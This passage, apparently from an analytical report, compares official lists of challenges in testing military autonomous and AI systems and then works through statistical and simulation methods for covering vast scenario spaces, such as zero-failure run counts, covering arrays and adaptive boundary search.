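- behaviour is probabilistic;
- enemies can attack the AI models themselves;
- AI is hard to explain and to audit;
- frequent updates to fielded systems need testing at the same pace;
- testers need new methods for AI-related cyberattacks throughout a system's life;
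- fielded systems need instruments that record how their performance changes.

The entries are uneven, since two concern attacks, several concern continual change, and the last is a remedy. The committee was clearer when it combined two of the difficulties into one "fundamental and persistent challenge", namely that testers do not know what requirements to test against. If a system behaves probabilistically and changes as it takes in new data, a test result from March may not describe the system in service in June.

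The committee also divided AI into three kinds by the testing each requires, a distinction the Pentagon's lists lack. An element is a single algorithm, such as a route planner, inside a larger system, and testers can largely examine it in isolation. An independent system combines several elements and interacts with people only through fixed interfaces. In a joint cognitive system, a person and a machine share a task that neither could do alone, as a pilot and a modern aircraft do. This kind is the hardest to test because small mismatches between human and machine are difficult to anticipate or simulate. The kinds are also easy to confuse. For example, an operator who can talk to an independent system through a chatbot may expect it to behave like a partner.

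Leahy and colleagues started from causes. They traced the difficulty of verification to uncertainty and context. Uncertainty matters because engineers often verify a model of the system and its surroundings, and they cannot put into the model something that nobody has thought of. Context means the legal, ethical and social circumstances of a decision. Designers of ordinary software settle such matters at the design stage, outside verification. A machine that makes its own decisions has to act lawfully while it is running, so engineers must turn those expectations into requirements that they can check. The group recommended research in five areas:

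- requirements (stating "reasonable" behaviour precisely enough to check);
- semantics (connecting what the sensors register with what the software decides and what the machine then does);
- operating envelopes (recognising when a system has left the conditions that its designers assumed, and choosing what it should do next);
- verification techniques (new methods for planning and diagnostic software and for the models that it relies on);
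- a wider view of verification (presenting the evidence in different forms to users, regulators, insurers and bystanders).

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a vehicle have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Assuming a constant accident rate, testers would need about three million hours without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that the vehicle met the requirement, during which it would be on the road unverified. Engineers normally avoid this by deriving reliability targets for the sensors, actuators and control system. Leahy and colleagues expect that approach to need revision for software that interprets, plans and decides in new ways.

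The AIAA task force numbered ten gaps in safety assurance. The first six appear under the heading of machine learning, though several would apply to any complex autonomous system:

- each layer of the software may represent the world differently and make different assumptions;
- components may produce emergent behaviour when engineers combine them;
- engineers do not know how to design layers that they can swap and verify separately without losing assurance;
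- machine-learned perception is hard to verify, so the design around it has to keep the outcome safe;
- systems need to detect and respond to failures faster than people can;
- teams of vehicles, or of vehicles and people, are much harder to assure than one vehicle;
- government purchasing fixes requirements too early for fast-changing technology;
- standard test requirements can demand great effort without demonstrating safety;
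- certifiers concentrate on proving safety when they should be managing risk;
- systems need more run-time monitors, designed so that they do not intervene too readily.

The task force counted education as a separate group of gaps, from schools to mid-career training.

CNAS did not number its challenges, but they can be inferred from its recommendations. AI systems cannot readily explain why they chose a course of action, and they are sensitive to their training data. Principles such as "equitability" do not specify anything a tester can measure. A component can also score well on technical measures without helping the mission. The most distinctive item is "hidden AI", meaning AI techniques that a system contains without its users or testers knowing. This differs from the guidebook's black box components because testers can plan around a component they know is opaque, but not around AI the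 contractor never mentioned. CNAS therefore wants contracts to require disclosure.

### Disagreements and omissions

The compilers disagree about whether AI behaves randomly. The National Academies committee included probabilistic behaviour among its eleven differences. The AIAA task force argued that a neural network may try actions at random during training, but that the finished controller will probably be deterministic, giving the same response whenever it is in the same state. The task force was concerned instead that a slightly different state can produce a drastically different response. Mean time between failures works for physical parts that wear out, but it is a poor measure of this kind of risk. AIAA's account is more exact for a network that has stopped learning. The distinction may matter little on a test range, because no two runs have exactly the same light, wind and sensor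 noise, so even a deterministic controller can look erratic.

The lists also differ on safety during tests. Haugh and colleagues warned that early software is likely to contain major bugs, which are dangerous in a fast or armed machine that operates itself. CNAS wants the Pentagon to broaden its test safety policies because the risk to human life is different when nobody is on board, and expects this to make testing more efficient. Both positions are reasonable. An uncrewed system puts no crew at risk, but it can still injure range staff or bystanders, so any relaxation of the rules would have to depend on who is within reach.

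The task force and the IEEE group also differ in what they expect of run-time monitors. AIAA's example is an automatic system that detects an imminent collision, manoeuvres to avoid it and then returns control to the pilot or autopilot. It works because the safe action is obvious. In Leahy and colleagues' example, a monitor detects that a vehicle's brakes have weakened but cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous conditions. Somebody still has to choose and verify that fallback.

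The AIAA task force's most useful addition is its proposal that engineers consider the "return on assurance" from each check, meaning how much justified confidence it provides for the money. The task force suggests that a less thoroughly assured aircraft can still operate safely within carefully chosen limits, for example on where it may fly. Commanders also accept some risks that airlines would not, such as losing an uncrewed aircraft to complete a mission. This approach is sensible, but it depends on estimating the risk, and the task force itself says that engineers lack a good measure of risk for autonomous systems.

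The National Academies committee also found that nobody below the Air Force secretary and the two service chiefs had the authority to make the service-wide changes that AI testing needs. It recommended appointing a senior official to lead those changes.

Some omissions follow from the lists' scope. Leahy and colleagues deliberately excluded validation, certification and AI as a subject in its own right. They also don't discuss an enemy. Their examples come mainly from driving and health care, where hostile interference is less central than in war. The AIAA task force acknowledged a gap in security but put it outside the scope of its ten gaps. Another of its omissions looks accidental, since it promised to address machine-learning components that continue to adapt in service, but none of the ten gaps mentions them.

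The National Academies committee did not include state-space explosion or emergent behaviour among its eleven differences, although elsewhere it asked how much testing is enough and warned of cascading effects when several AI systems interact. The cases it studied may explain the omissions. The Air Force's AI work had concentrated on image recognition and language processing, and software that labels photographs has fewer ways to behave unexpectedly than a vehicle that acts on what it sees.

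## The lists compared item by item

The table below matches difficulties by content because titles alone are unreliable. A difficulty counts as present in a list if it has its own heading, however it is worded, and as partial if it comes up only inside another entry. Remarks elsewhere in the same document do not count. Each row is a difficulty that has its own heading in at least two lists.

The table covers the Department of Defense working group's ten entries from 2015, the ten challenges that Haugh and colleagues published for IDA in 2018, and the fifteen in the Department of Defense guidebook of 2025. It also includes the National Academies' eleven differences, because that committee studied military testing, and the five research areas of Leahy and colleagues, because they come closest to being independent of the Pentagon. The columns for these last two lists show only items that have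 their own entry, not partial matches, because the National Academies' entries are narrow and the five research areas very broad, so "partial" would mean something different in each.

The August 2015 workshop has no column because it overlapped with the working group, so a match between the two would largely count the same opinion twice.

Brackets mark a partial match, and a dash means no match. Long titles are shortened, and the National Academies column is paraphrased.

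| Difficulty | Working group, 2015 | IDA, 2018 | Guidebook, 2025 | National Academies, 2023 | Leahy and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More conditions than anyone can test | State-space explosion | – | Test adequacy and coverage | – | – |
| Unfamiliar or changing surroundings | Unpredictable environments | (in Emergent behaviour) | (in Requirements) | Use in unfamiliar settings | Operating envelopes |
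| Emergent behaviour | Emergent behaviour | Emergent behaviour | (in Black box components) | – | – |
| People and machines working together | Human-machine communication | Human trust | Human-autonomy teaming | – | – |
| Requirements that nobody can check | Lack of verifiable requirements | (in Linking performance to behaviours) | Requirements | – | Requirements |
| Reasoning that testers cannot see | (in Human-machine communication) | Instrumenting machine thinking | Black box components | AI hard to explain and audit | – |
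| The machine's internal picture of the world | – | Comparing AI models to reality | (in Testing the OODA loop) | – | Semantics |
| Training data | – | Verification and validation of training data | Data | Dependence on data | – |
| Learning in service | (in Lack of test capabilities) | Post-fielding changes | Dynamic learning | Learning in service | – |
| Checks after fielding | Lack of run-time verification | (in Post-fielding changes) | Testing as a continuum | Frequent updates in service | – |
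| Hostile interference | (in Lack of verifiable requirements) | Exploitable vulnerabilities | Exploitable vulnerabilities | Attacks on AI models | – |
| Safety | (in Lack of run-time verification) | Elevated safety concerns | Safety | – | – |
| Test ranges, tools and staff | Lack of test capabilities | (in Concept of operations and training) | Infrastructure; Personnel | – | – |
| Making parts and systems work together | Lack of modelling and interface standards | (in Linking performance to behaviours) | Integration and interoperability | – | – |

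Human-machine teaming is the only difficulty with its own heading in all three defence lists (the working group's, IDA's and the guidebook's). If partial matches count, eleven of the fourteen difficulties appear in all three, though much of this overlap is below the level of headings. No difficulty has its own heading in more than three of the five columns.

The working group's list and IDA's have matching headings in only two rows, emergent behaviour and human-machine teaming. The guidebook matches each of those lists in six rows. Twelve of its fifteen headings correspond to one in an earlier defence list, and the exceptions are the OODA loop, ethics and mission evolution. Merging the two earlier lists would have produced something very similar, but so might ten years of work on the same problems, and the table does not show which explanation is right.

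These counts also depend on how finely each list divides the subject. The working group put test ranges and skills into one entry, while the Department of Defense gave infrastructure and personnel separate headings in 2025. Entries also overlap within a single list. According to the department, nine of its thirteen specific challenges expand on the same overarching challenge, the move to continuous testing.

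### State-space explosion, worked in full

The top row was the hardest to match. "State-space explosion" and "test adequacy and coverage" have no words in common, and the first describes a machine while the second describes a set of tests.

In 2015, the Department of Defense working group described a decision space that grows exponentially as conditions, factors and interactions multiply. In its 2025 guidebook, the department defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system, and adds that simulation specialists call these conditions the state space. That term justifies matching the two entries, because it shows that both concern a system that can meet far more conditions than testers can try.

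The two entries differ in scope. The working group included non-determinism and considered the machine's own decisions as well as its surroundings. The guidebook entry is mostly about the surroundings: weather, terrain, bystanders, enemies and teammates. It also covers the quality of each trial, since a thousand unrealistic tests may reveal less than a few good ones. The entries count as a full match here because each list has a heading for the problem they share, though they would be a partial match under a rule that required the same scope.

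IDA's list has a dash in this row, although an exploding state space is one of the five attributes Tate started from. In IDA's scheme it is therefore a cause of challenges, which would explain why it is not listed as one.

That explanation is incomplete. Emergent behaviour, a lack of transparency and behaviour that changes over time are also among Tate's five attributes, and all three have close counterparts among the ten challenges. If IDA had consistently kept causes off its list, it would have left these out too.

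The 2018 paper suggests another reason. Haugh and colleagues argued that good performance in a limited set of test scenarios would not generally be enough to validate a machine's decisions, and that testers would need to measure what happens inside the software. On this view, testers need instruments because they cannot test everything. The researchers may therefore have felt that the first challenge on their list, "instrumenting machine thinking," already covered the old problem of being unable to test everything.

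### What appeared, vanished or changed category

**Post-acceptance testing**, which takes place after the armed forces have accepted a system, was one of the eight challenge areas at the August 2015 workshop. In the guidebook, the Department of Defense instead treats it as a method and recommends it for nine of the fifteen challenges. Similarly, the working group recorded the lack of run-time checking as a gap in 2015, and ten years later the department recommended run-time assurance for twelve challenges.

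There has probably been some progress, but listing earlier problems as solutions is poor evidence for it. The department does not claim that its methods are sufficient to guarantee success, and it concedes that information on some of them is limited. The guidebook still lists systems that change after acceptance as a challenge, under dynamic learning.

The distinction between a challenge and a method was never clear. Haugh and colleagues listed the instrumentation of machine thinking as a challenge and, a few pages later, listed cognitive instrumentation, which is much the same thing, as one of four approaches to overcoming the challenges. A compiler can call such a technique a challenge because testers lack it, or a method because they ought to use it.

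**Emergent behaviour** had its own heading in 2015 and 2018 but has none in the guidebook. The Department of Defense still lists it at the start of the guidebook's chapter on challenges, among the features of autonomous systems that give rise to the challenges, and mentions it again as a risk of black box components. In its advice on methods, the department also cautions that integration testing cannot detect every emergent behaviour. The department therefore treats emergent behaviour as a source of challenges, roughly as IDA treated state-space explosion.

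The guidebook's matrix of challenges and methods has a column for each heading, and none for emergent behaviour. A planner worried about emergent behaviour has to guess that the relevant advice is under black box components or perhaps integration.

The Department of Defense's guidebook also splits up IDA's entry on the **concept of operations**, the description of how people will use a system. Unclear or late concepts of operations appear under requirements, human-autonomy teaming and test coverage, so a reader who compared only the headings would think the department had dropped the subject.

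**Training data** first appears as a heading in IDA's list. The working group wrote about learning software in 2015 but had no entry on the examples it learns from. Haugh and colleagues thought such data needed formal checking and accreditation, as simulations already did. By 2025 the entry covered data of every kind, including test results, intelligence about enemies and information that contractors hold. The obvious explanation for why the entry was added is the growing military use of machine learning, though none of the compilers gives this explanation.

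Only the guidebook has headings for **ethics** and **mission evolution**. The ethics heading seems to come from policy. A May 2021 memorandum from the deputy secretary of defence set out five ethical principles for AI, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that testers have no established standards for applying them. The working group and IDA compiled their lists before that memorandum.

Crews were finding new uses for weapons before mission evolution was listed as a test challenge. The department's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for buildings and other fixed targets, which aircrews learned to use against moving vehicles. Nobody had to list this as a challenge, because the crews worked out the technique themselves. If the weapon makes its own decisions, testers will probably have to show that it can handle the new use.

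### Three kinds of item

The lists mix properties of the system, shortcomings of test methods and shortcomings of institutions. One way to tell them apart is by what would resolve them. Engineers would have to build a different machine to eliminate emergent behaviour. Researchers would have to develop better measures of human-machine teaming. The armed forces could address the shortage of people who understand both testing and autonomy with existing knowledge, by hiring and training them.

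The four challenges in the Department of Defense's 2015 strategy are mainly properties of the system or its surroundings, while the six gaps are mainly shortcomings of methods and institutions. IDA's titles almost all concern properties or methods. The guidebook covers properties, methods and institutions, and its institutional entries are infrastructure, personnel and the move to continuous testing, as one would expect from an office that has to run tests.

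Many entries combine different kinds of problem. Suppose a tester cannot find out why a vehicle stopped. Its vision software may be a neural network with no readable chain of reasoning, which is a property of the machine. Or the software may record its internal states in a form that no existing tool can interpret, which is a shortcoming of method. Or the contractor may have a good explanation and refuse to share it. A better contract would solve the problem only in the last case.

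Two entries can therefore match in the table and still differ in substance, as they do in the training data row. The IDA entry, by Haugh and colleagues, is about the quality of the training examples. The Department of Defense guidebook shares that concern, but its entry also covers contractors who claim that key data are proprietary and enemies who conceal how they would behave. A research programme on labelling would address all the labelling problems in IDA's entry but only a small part of the guidebook's.

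The Institute for Defense Analyses matched its ten challenges to existing methods as well as to possible new ones, so a challenge's presence on a list does not mean that testers have no methods for it.

### What the overlap proves

The number of lists in the table that include a difficulty may be a poor guide to how serious it is, partly because the American lists share authors. An item that recurs from 2015 to 2025 may reflect the same group's judgement repeated several times.

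Human-machine teaming is the only difficulty with its own heading in all three defence lists, yet it has no entry in either outside list. But the National Academies committee discussed it elsewhere in its report and called joint human-machine systems the hardest kind to test. Similarly, Leahy and colleagues have no heading for state-space explosion, but the Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group, possibly their committee's forerunner, began with that problem. A dash in the table is therefore weak evidence that a compiler thought a difficulty unimportant.

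Matches between lists are somewhat better evidence, particularly where they include the list by Leahy and colleagues. That list, the working group's and the National Academies' each have a heading for unfamiliar surroundings. Leahy and colleagues' list, the working group's and the guidebook's each have one for requirements. The National Academies committee also described not knowing what requirements to test against as a fundamental problem, though not in its eleven entries. Of all the difficulties listed, these two are the most likely to reflect agreement that did not come from copying.

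Four difficulties (hidden reasoning, training data, learning in service and hostile interference) have headings in IDA's list, the guidebook and the National Academies' list but not in the other two. All four are prominent problems of machine learning. The National Academies committee had been asked about AI specifically, whereas Leahy and colleagues excluded AI as a subject in its own right, and the working group compiled its list before military interest in machine learning had grown so much. The lists agree in these rows partly because of how their compilers defined the subject.

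Even fully independent agreement between the lists would show only that a difficulty exists, not how serious it is. An unranked list gives a missing software tool the same weight as a machine that might kill a bystander. Safety has its own heading in only two of the five columns, so a ranking by count would put it near the bottom. Yet according to the Department of Defense, when organisers surveyed participants at the 2022 workshop, safety came out as the most critical challenge. The respondents were people who chose to attend one workshop, so their answers do not settle the order, but they are direct judgements of severity.

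Defenders of the lists can reply that the compilers wrote for research funders, students and test planners, and each had reason to leave out whatever its readers could not use, yet they arrived at much the same difficulties. The compilers were also willing to drop prominent items, so the ones that remain were at least kept through several rounds of selection. IDA left out the working group's first entry, and the department dropped the heading for emergent behaviour that both earlier lists had.

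This reply makes a convincing case that the difficulties are real. People who test, fund and study these systems would be unlikely to keep listing the same imaginary problems for ten years, even if they met often. It supports the ranking much less, because a compiler can keep an item without comparing it with the others. A ranking would need evidence of which difficulties had delayed programmes, caused accidents or let faults through into service. The three defence lists contain no figures on this for autonomous systems.

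## Testing across more scenarios than can be run

Because of state-space explosion, testers can try only a tiny share of the scenarios an autonomous system might meet and must infer how it would behave in the rest. Every method of inferring this depends on an assumption about the untested scenarios, and autonomy makes most of those assumptions doubtful.

### How the state space grows

The behaviour of an uncrewed truck carrying supplies along a road may depend on rain, light, slope, load, the number of people nearby and many other factors. If testers divide each of fifteen factors into four levels, such as no rain, drizzle, steady rain and downpour, there are 4^15, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. Each further factor multiplies the total by four.

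| Factors, at four levels each | Combinations | Time on 1,000 simulators, at one run per second each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 million | 17 minutes |
| 15 | 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 25 | 1.13 quadrillion | 36,000 years |

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face "billions to trillions" of combinations, which is what fifteen to twenty factors with four levels each would produce. The department's own list is longer, with ten factors for weather, eight for terrain and seven for background clutter, plus others for enemies and teammates. The first 25 alone give more than a quadrillion combinations at four levels each, or about 850 billion at three, so the total depends heavily on how finely testers divide each factor. Some factors, such as temperature, have no natural divisions. Some combinations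 are also impossible, such as deep snow on a hot day. The department's figure is therefore best taken as a rough indication of scale.

These totals assume that the truck reacts only to the scene in front of it, but a real truck would also have a memory. Suppose one of four things happens at each junction: the road is clear, the road is blocked, a pedestrian steps out or the satellite signal drops. A route with ten junctions then allows 4^10, or just over a million, different journeys for every setting of the other factors. A truck that lost its signal at the third junction may still have a wrong estimate of its position at the seventh, so two identical trucks can meet the same scene and act differently. Sparrow and colleagues note that if the software also learns in service, it is hard even to predict which states it could reach.

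People and other machines also complicate testing because they react to what the truck does. A pedestrian may stop, run or wave, depending on whether the truck slows down, so testers cannot write out the whole scenario beforehand. An enemy will look for the conditions that the truck handles worst.

Unpredictable environments, which the working group listed separately from state-space explosion, need a different remedy. More computing power helps testers cover a long list of known factors, but not a factor that nobody thought to include. Sparrow and colleagues describe how a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road at night, away from a crosswalk. Such a crossing is ordinary, but testers who had placed pedestrians only at crosswalks would never have tried it, however many runs they made.

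Not every autonomous system has this problem. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of anti-lock brakes, which decide when to pump by comparing a simple sensor reading with a threshold. Standard tests work well for such devices because few things can vary. Testing gets harder as designers add sensors and give the software control of steering, acceleration and braking, and at some point exhaustive testing becomes infeasible.

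Test coverage differs from code coverage, which is the share of a program's code that runs during testing. A typical neural network runs almost the same code for every image, so one photograph could give nearly complete code coverage and reveal almost nothing about how the truck copes with fog. Counting scenarios is not much more helpful, because three thousand runs would be about 0.0003 per cent of the fifteen-factor total, and ten times as many would still be a negligible share. Test coverage depends more on how much each run reveals about similar scenarios.

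### What a series of clean runs proves

The simplest approach is to draw scenarios at random, run them and count the failures. Suppose the truck fails in a proportion *p* of scenarios. The chance that one random run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* need enough runs that a truck with that rate would get through all of them no more than 5 per cent of the time:

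(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, gives:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so testers need 2,995 runs without a failure. At eight live runs a day, that would take 375 working days. If even one run failed, the results would no longer support the claim. A plan that allows for one failure needs about 4,740 runs.

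When *p* is small, the formula comes to roughly 3 divided by *p*. Koopman and Wagner applied this rule of thumb to driverless taxis in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016). New York's 13,437 licensed taxis drive about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one every 134 million miles. To show that a driverless taxi was at least as safe, a developer would need to drive about three times that distance, or 400 million miles, without a critical crash. A hundred test cars, each driving as far each year as a New York taxi, would take 57 years to cover that distance.

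Military safety standards can be stricter still. According to Sparrow and colleagues, weapons that contain explosives typically enter service only after analysts have put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. Proving this directly would take three million or thirty million runs without a failure, so analysts rely on other arguments. For example, if a fuze has two safety devices that fail independently, each less than once in a thousand times, both will fail together less than once in a million times. Engineers could support that figure with about 3,000 tests of each device, though with slightly less confidence.

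This shortcut is much harder to use for the truck. Its braking and steering decisions may both depend on the same camera and picture of the road, so an error in either would affect both decisions. The department also notes in its guidebook that machine-learning components may have no underlying physical model for predicting their outputs.

The 2,995 runs are also evidence only about the mix of scenarios from which testers drew them. Suppose the truck fails once in every 20 journeys in fog and never in clear weather, and that fog makes up 1 per cent of the test scenarios. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, so a claim that it fails less than once in a thousand runs would be true. If a commander then sends it to a coast where half the journeys are foggy, the failure rate rises to 1 in 40. For autonomous systems, Sparrow and colleagues expect the true mix to be unknown even without an enemy,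 whose presence may shift it towards the worst cases.

A single failure rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment. For example, the trucks in a convoy of identical vehicles might all leave the road at the same bend.

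### Designed experiments and covering arrays

Suppose testers run a designed experiment on the truck's stopping distance and give each of the fifteen factors only two levels. That still makes 32,768 combinations. They then fit an equation with one number for the average distance, one for the effect of each factor and one for the effect of each pair of factors. The equation has 121 unknown numbers (1 + 15 + 105), so they need at least 121 runs. They can then use it to predict the stopping distance for every combination they did not try.

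As with the missile, the saving depends on combinations of three or more factors having negligible effects of their own. It also requires testers to have included all the factors that matter, and stopping distance to change smoothly between levels. Engineers have good physical reasons to expect most of this from brakes, but much less reason to expect it from the software that decides when to apply them.

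A covering array has a more modest purpose. Its runs include every combination of levels for any two factors at least once, so a fault that two factors trigger between them should appear somewhere. Take three on-off factors: rain, darkness and a slope. There are eight combinations, but four runs are enough to cover every pair:

- dry, light and flat;
- dry, dark and sloping;
- wet, light and sloping;
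- wet, dark and flat.

For the truck's fifteen factors at four levels each, 32 runs are enough to cover every pair of settings. A standard table of 16 runs covers every pair among five four-level factors. To extend it to fifteen, testers can sort the factors into three groups of five and number them one to five within each group. In the first 16 runs, they give factors with the same number the same setting, which covers every pair of factors with different numbers. In the other 16, they give factors in the same group the same setting, which covers the remaining pairs, since factors that share a number are always in different groups. The same method works for up to 25 factors, which have about a quadrillion combinations.

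That figure is too optimistic for certifying a truck, because the array will reliably catch a fault only if two factors are enough to cause it. A fault that needs five particular settings at once occurs in one of every 1,024 combinations, and 32 runs chosen without knowledge of the fault would have about a 3 per cent chance of including it. Testers can cover every set of three or more factors instead, but the array grows quickly, and covering every set of five takes at least 1,024 runs.

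The method also assumes that the fault appears whenever the settings occur together. Software that responds differently from run to run might work correctly on the one run that contains the dangerous pair. Testers cannot put the 32 runs into the zero-failure formula either, because they did not choose the runs at random. Covering arrays can find simple faults early and with few runs, but they do not provide an estimate of how often the truck will fail in service.

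### The dispute over statistical designs

Defence test offices and IDA researchers have placed different weight on statistical designs. The department's rules require programmes to use scientific test and analysis techniques, and the department considers coverage the most important problem these techniques can address.

The recommended approach is to break the problem into smaller ones. Testers divide the system into components or behaviours, such as perception, planning and control, and design a small experiment for each. They run the experiments in sequence so that each can build on earlier results. If the first shows that the truck's load makes no difference to how well it detects pedestrians, testers can leave load out of the next and use the runs to test light and rain. They can carry evidence from one stage to the next using Bayesian statistics, a way of updating an estimate as new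 data arrive.

Testing every combination of the truck's fifteen factors would take more than a billion runs. If the factors fall into three groups of five that do not affect one another, testers can instead try every combination within each group, which takes 3 × 4^5, or 3,072, runs.

Sparrow and colleagues reply that the state space of an advanced autonomous system is too complex and nonlinear for such designs to guarantee adequate coverage. Tate's reasons are that testers do not know all the factors and cannot assume that behaviour is smooth between the points they test. Suppose the truck detects a pedestrian when the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon and again at 20 degrees. An equation fitted to those results would predict success at 15 degrees. But if light at that angle reflects off the bonnet into the camera, the truck might miss the pedestrian.

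The objection is convincing, but it is aimed at the word "guarantee". Tate says that testers cannot rely *solely* on designed experiments. He matched the method to six of IDA's ten challenges and listed rapid automated sequential test design among the new methods testers will need. The department acknowledges that coverage is harder when small changes in conditions alter a system's performance. Both sides therefore accept that testers should use statistical designs in sequence, and that some systems will behave erratically between test points.

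They have more reason to disagree about whether testers can divide the system at all. The calculation with three groups works only if no failure depends on a combination of factors from different groups. Testing perception separately from planning could miss a sensor error that distorts every later step, which is the danger the department described in the OODA loop. Small designs are a sensible way to learn about components, but a certifier would also need evidence from the assembled system.

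One way to justify the assumptions is to examine how the system works internally. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, argue that testers cannot draw conclusions about scenarios they have not run if the system is a black box. If testers can establish that the truck's planner uses only distance and speed, they can safely ignore the colour of the vehicle ahead when they test the planner. Otherwise, colour might matter, and they need more runs to cover it.

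### Searching for failures

Testers can also let earlier results decide which scenario to try next. Suppose the truck stops in time only if a pedestrian steps out beyond some distance between 0 and 100 metres. Testing every metre takes about 100 runs. A tester who starts at 50 metres and uses each result to halve the remaining interval can locate the boundary to within a metre in seven runs.

With many factors, the boundary becomes a complicated surface, and testers need software to trace it. Tate describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed. RAPT uses Gaussian process regression to fit a statistical model to data from simulations of the autonomy software. The model uses the machine's results in similar scenarios to predict how well it would do in an untried one.

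A common measure of the similarity between two scenarios is exp(−*d*²/2*ℓ*²), where *d* is the distance between their settings and *ℓ* controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of *ℓ* and 0.01 at 3*ℓ*. Nearby results therefore influence each prediction most, and predictions become less certain farther from completed runs.

RAPT then looks for regions with steep gradients, where a small change in conditions produces a large change in predicted performance. These regions may contain edge cases, in which the truck only just succeeds or only just fails. The tool uses the predictions to produce a test design that takes extra samples from these regions, where testers have most to learn, while still covering the rest of the space.

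Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, added a way to sort the results. Their software groups scenarios by performance mode, or kind of outcome. For the truck, the modes might be passing an obstacle on the left, passing it on the right or stopping. An engineer gets a varied set of scenarios from the boundaries between modes, where the machine's decision changes, instead of hundreds of near-copies of the same failure. The software also ranks scenarios by how well they reveal a change in the machine's behaviour, which helps with retesting after an update.

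The department recommends boundary search together with outlier detection, which finds results unusually far from the rest. Both methods suit opaque components because testers need only the inputs and outputs.

Adaptive search still depends on some smoothness, because a Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios usually have similar results and needs some sign of a gradient to follow. If the truck fails only within a narrow range of sun angles and none of the early simulations falls near it, the model will predict success there with unjustified confidence. Sparrow and colleagues called efficient searching one key to the state-space problem, but added that it might not be enough.

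Because the software searches for scenarios in which the truck is likely to fail, 300 failures in 1,000 adaptive runs do not mean that the truck has a 30 per cent failure rate. To calculate a rate, testers would have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs in service, which they usually don't know.

Domain randomisation is a less directed alternative. Developers first used it to train machine-learning models, varying a simulated world so widely that the model could not depend on its incidental details. The department explains that, in testing, an algorithm generates many scenarios by changing the surroundings, such as light, weather and terrain, and the machine itself, for example by adding sensor noise. Testers set the range for each factor and can repeat the same scenarios later.

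The zero-failure formula gives the number of random scenarios needed. If a dangerous region fills one-thousandth of the randomised space, 2,995 random runs have a 95 per cent chance of landing in it at least once. A region that fills one-millionth of the space requires about three million runs, which a thousand simulators could complete in 50 minutes if each did one run per second. Unlike adaptive search, random testing does not require similar scenarios to have similar results. The ranges must be wide enough to include the danger, and the department warns that badly chosen ranges can bias the results or produce unrealistic scenarios. A test is also less informative if the developer trained the software on the same randomised scenarios.

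The department's guidebook entries on boundary search and domain randomisation list expected benefits but no measured results, such as how many faults each method found that ordinary testing had missed. The case for both methods is therefore reasonable but mostly theoretical, and a programme manager with a fixed budget cannot tell from it how much to spend on either.

### Whether the simulator is right

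Simulation can make three million runs practical, but those runs test a simulated truck on a simulated road. The difference between simulated and real behaviour is known as the reality gap. The department attributes it to uncertainties, interactions and the behaviour of other agents that the simulation does not represent. It recommends that simulation complement live testing and never replace it.

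Speeding up a simulation may also make it less realistic, because some decision software works properly only at its normal pace. If each of the truck's runs has to last ten minutes, a thousand simulators would need about 20 years for the fifteen-factor case that took 12 days in the table. They could still complete three million random runs, but in three weeks. More detailed physics slows the simulation further, particularly with complicated terrain or several vehicles.

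The department's solution is to alternate between two kinds of test. Testers use simulation or mathematical analysis to examine as much of the state space as possible, then repeat a few of those scenarios under realistic conditions to check that the results agree. Boundary search can help them choose which ones to repeat.

A small number of live runs cannot directly confirm a very low failure rate. Suppose the simulated truck fails once in a million runs and the real one then completes 100 without a failure. Even if testers chose those 100 at random, the zero-failure formula shows only that the real truck fails in less than 3 per cent of scenarios. Any claim of a lower rate depends on the simulator.

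Live runs are more useful if testers compare measurements instead of counting passes. The department advises them to compare the variability of live and simulated results as well as the averages. For example, a simulated truck might stop in 12.0 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the real one in 12.1 metres, with a standard deviation of 2.0 metres. The averages are almost identical, but if a pedestrian is standing 14 metres away and the distances follow a normal distribution, the simulated truck would hit the pedestrian about once in 30,000 attempts and the real one about once in six.

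The department also prefers simulations that the government owns, so that the developer's goals do not influence the evaluation. It wants testers to run the machine's actual software in them where practical, because a simplified copy could leave out the fault that testers are looking for. This again depends on a contract that gives testers access to the software.

These checks work best for things that testers can measure on a test range, such as braking distances and sensor noise. A simulated enemy is much harder to validate, because nobody has reliable data on how a future opponent will try to deceive the truck. Testers can vary the enemy's behaviour widely, but a pass shows only that the truck coped with the tricks they thought of.

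Porter and colleagues propose a different approach for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They compare such a system to a medical resident, who trains in every skill but at first treats patients only under supervision. The armed forces would field the system's least risky capability first. During real missions and exercises, the software would record what it would have done with its riskier capabilities. Testers would use those records to decide when to give the system more responsibility and less supervision.

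This would give testers scenarios in roughly the proportions that the system meets in use, which no simulator can provide. The truck might follow a human-driven vehicle and record where it would have chosen a different route. But the records could not show what would have happened if the truck had acted on its choice. If the human driver stopped for a pedestrian and the truck would have driven on, nobody would know whether the pedestrian would have stepped back.

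## Verifying systems whose behaviour changes

Every method of inferring how a machine will behave in untested scenarios assumes that the machine in service is the same as the one tested. That assumption can fail in four ways: the machine may respond differently to the same input, it may learn in service, its developer may update the software, or commanders may give it a new mission. Challenge lists often group these together as adaptive or evolving behaviour, but each affects the value of old test results differently.

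### What each change does to an old result

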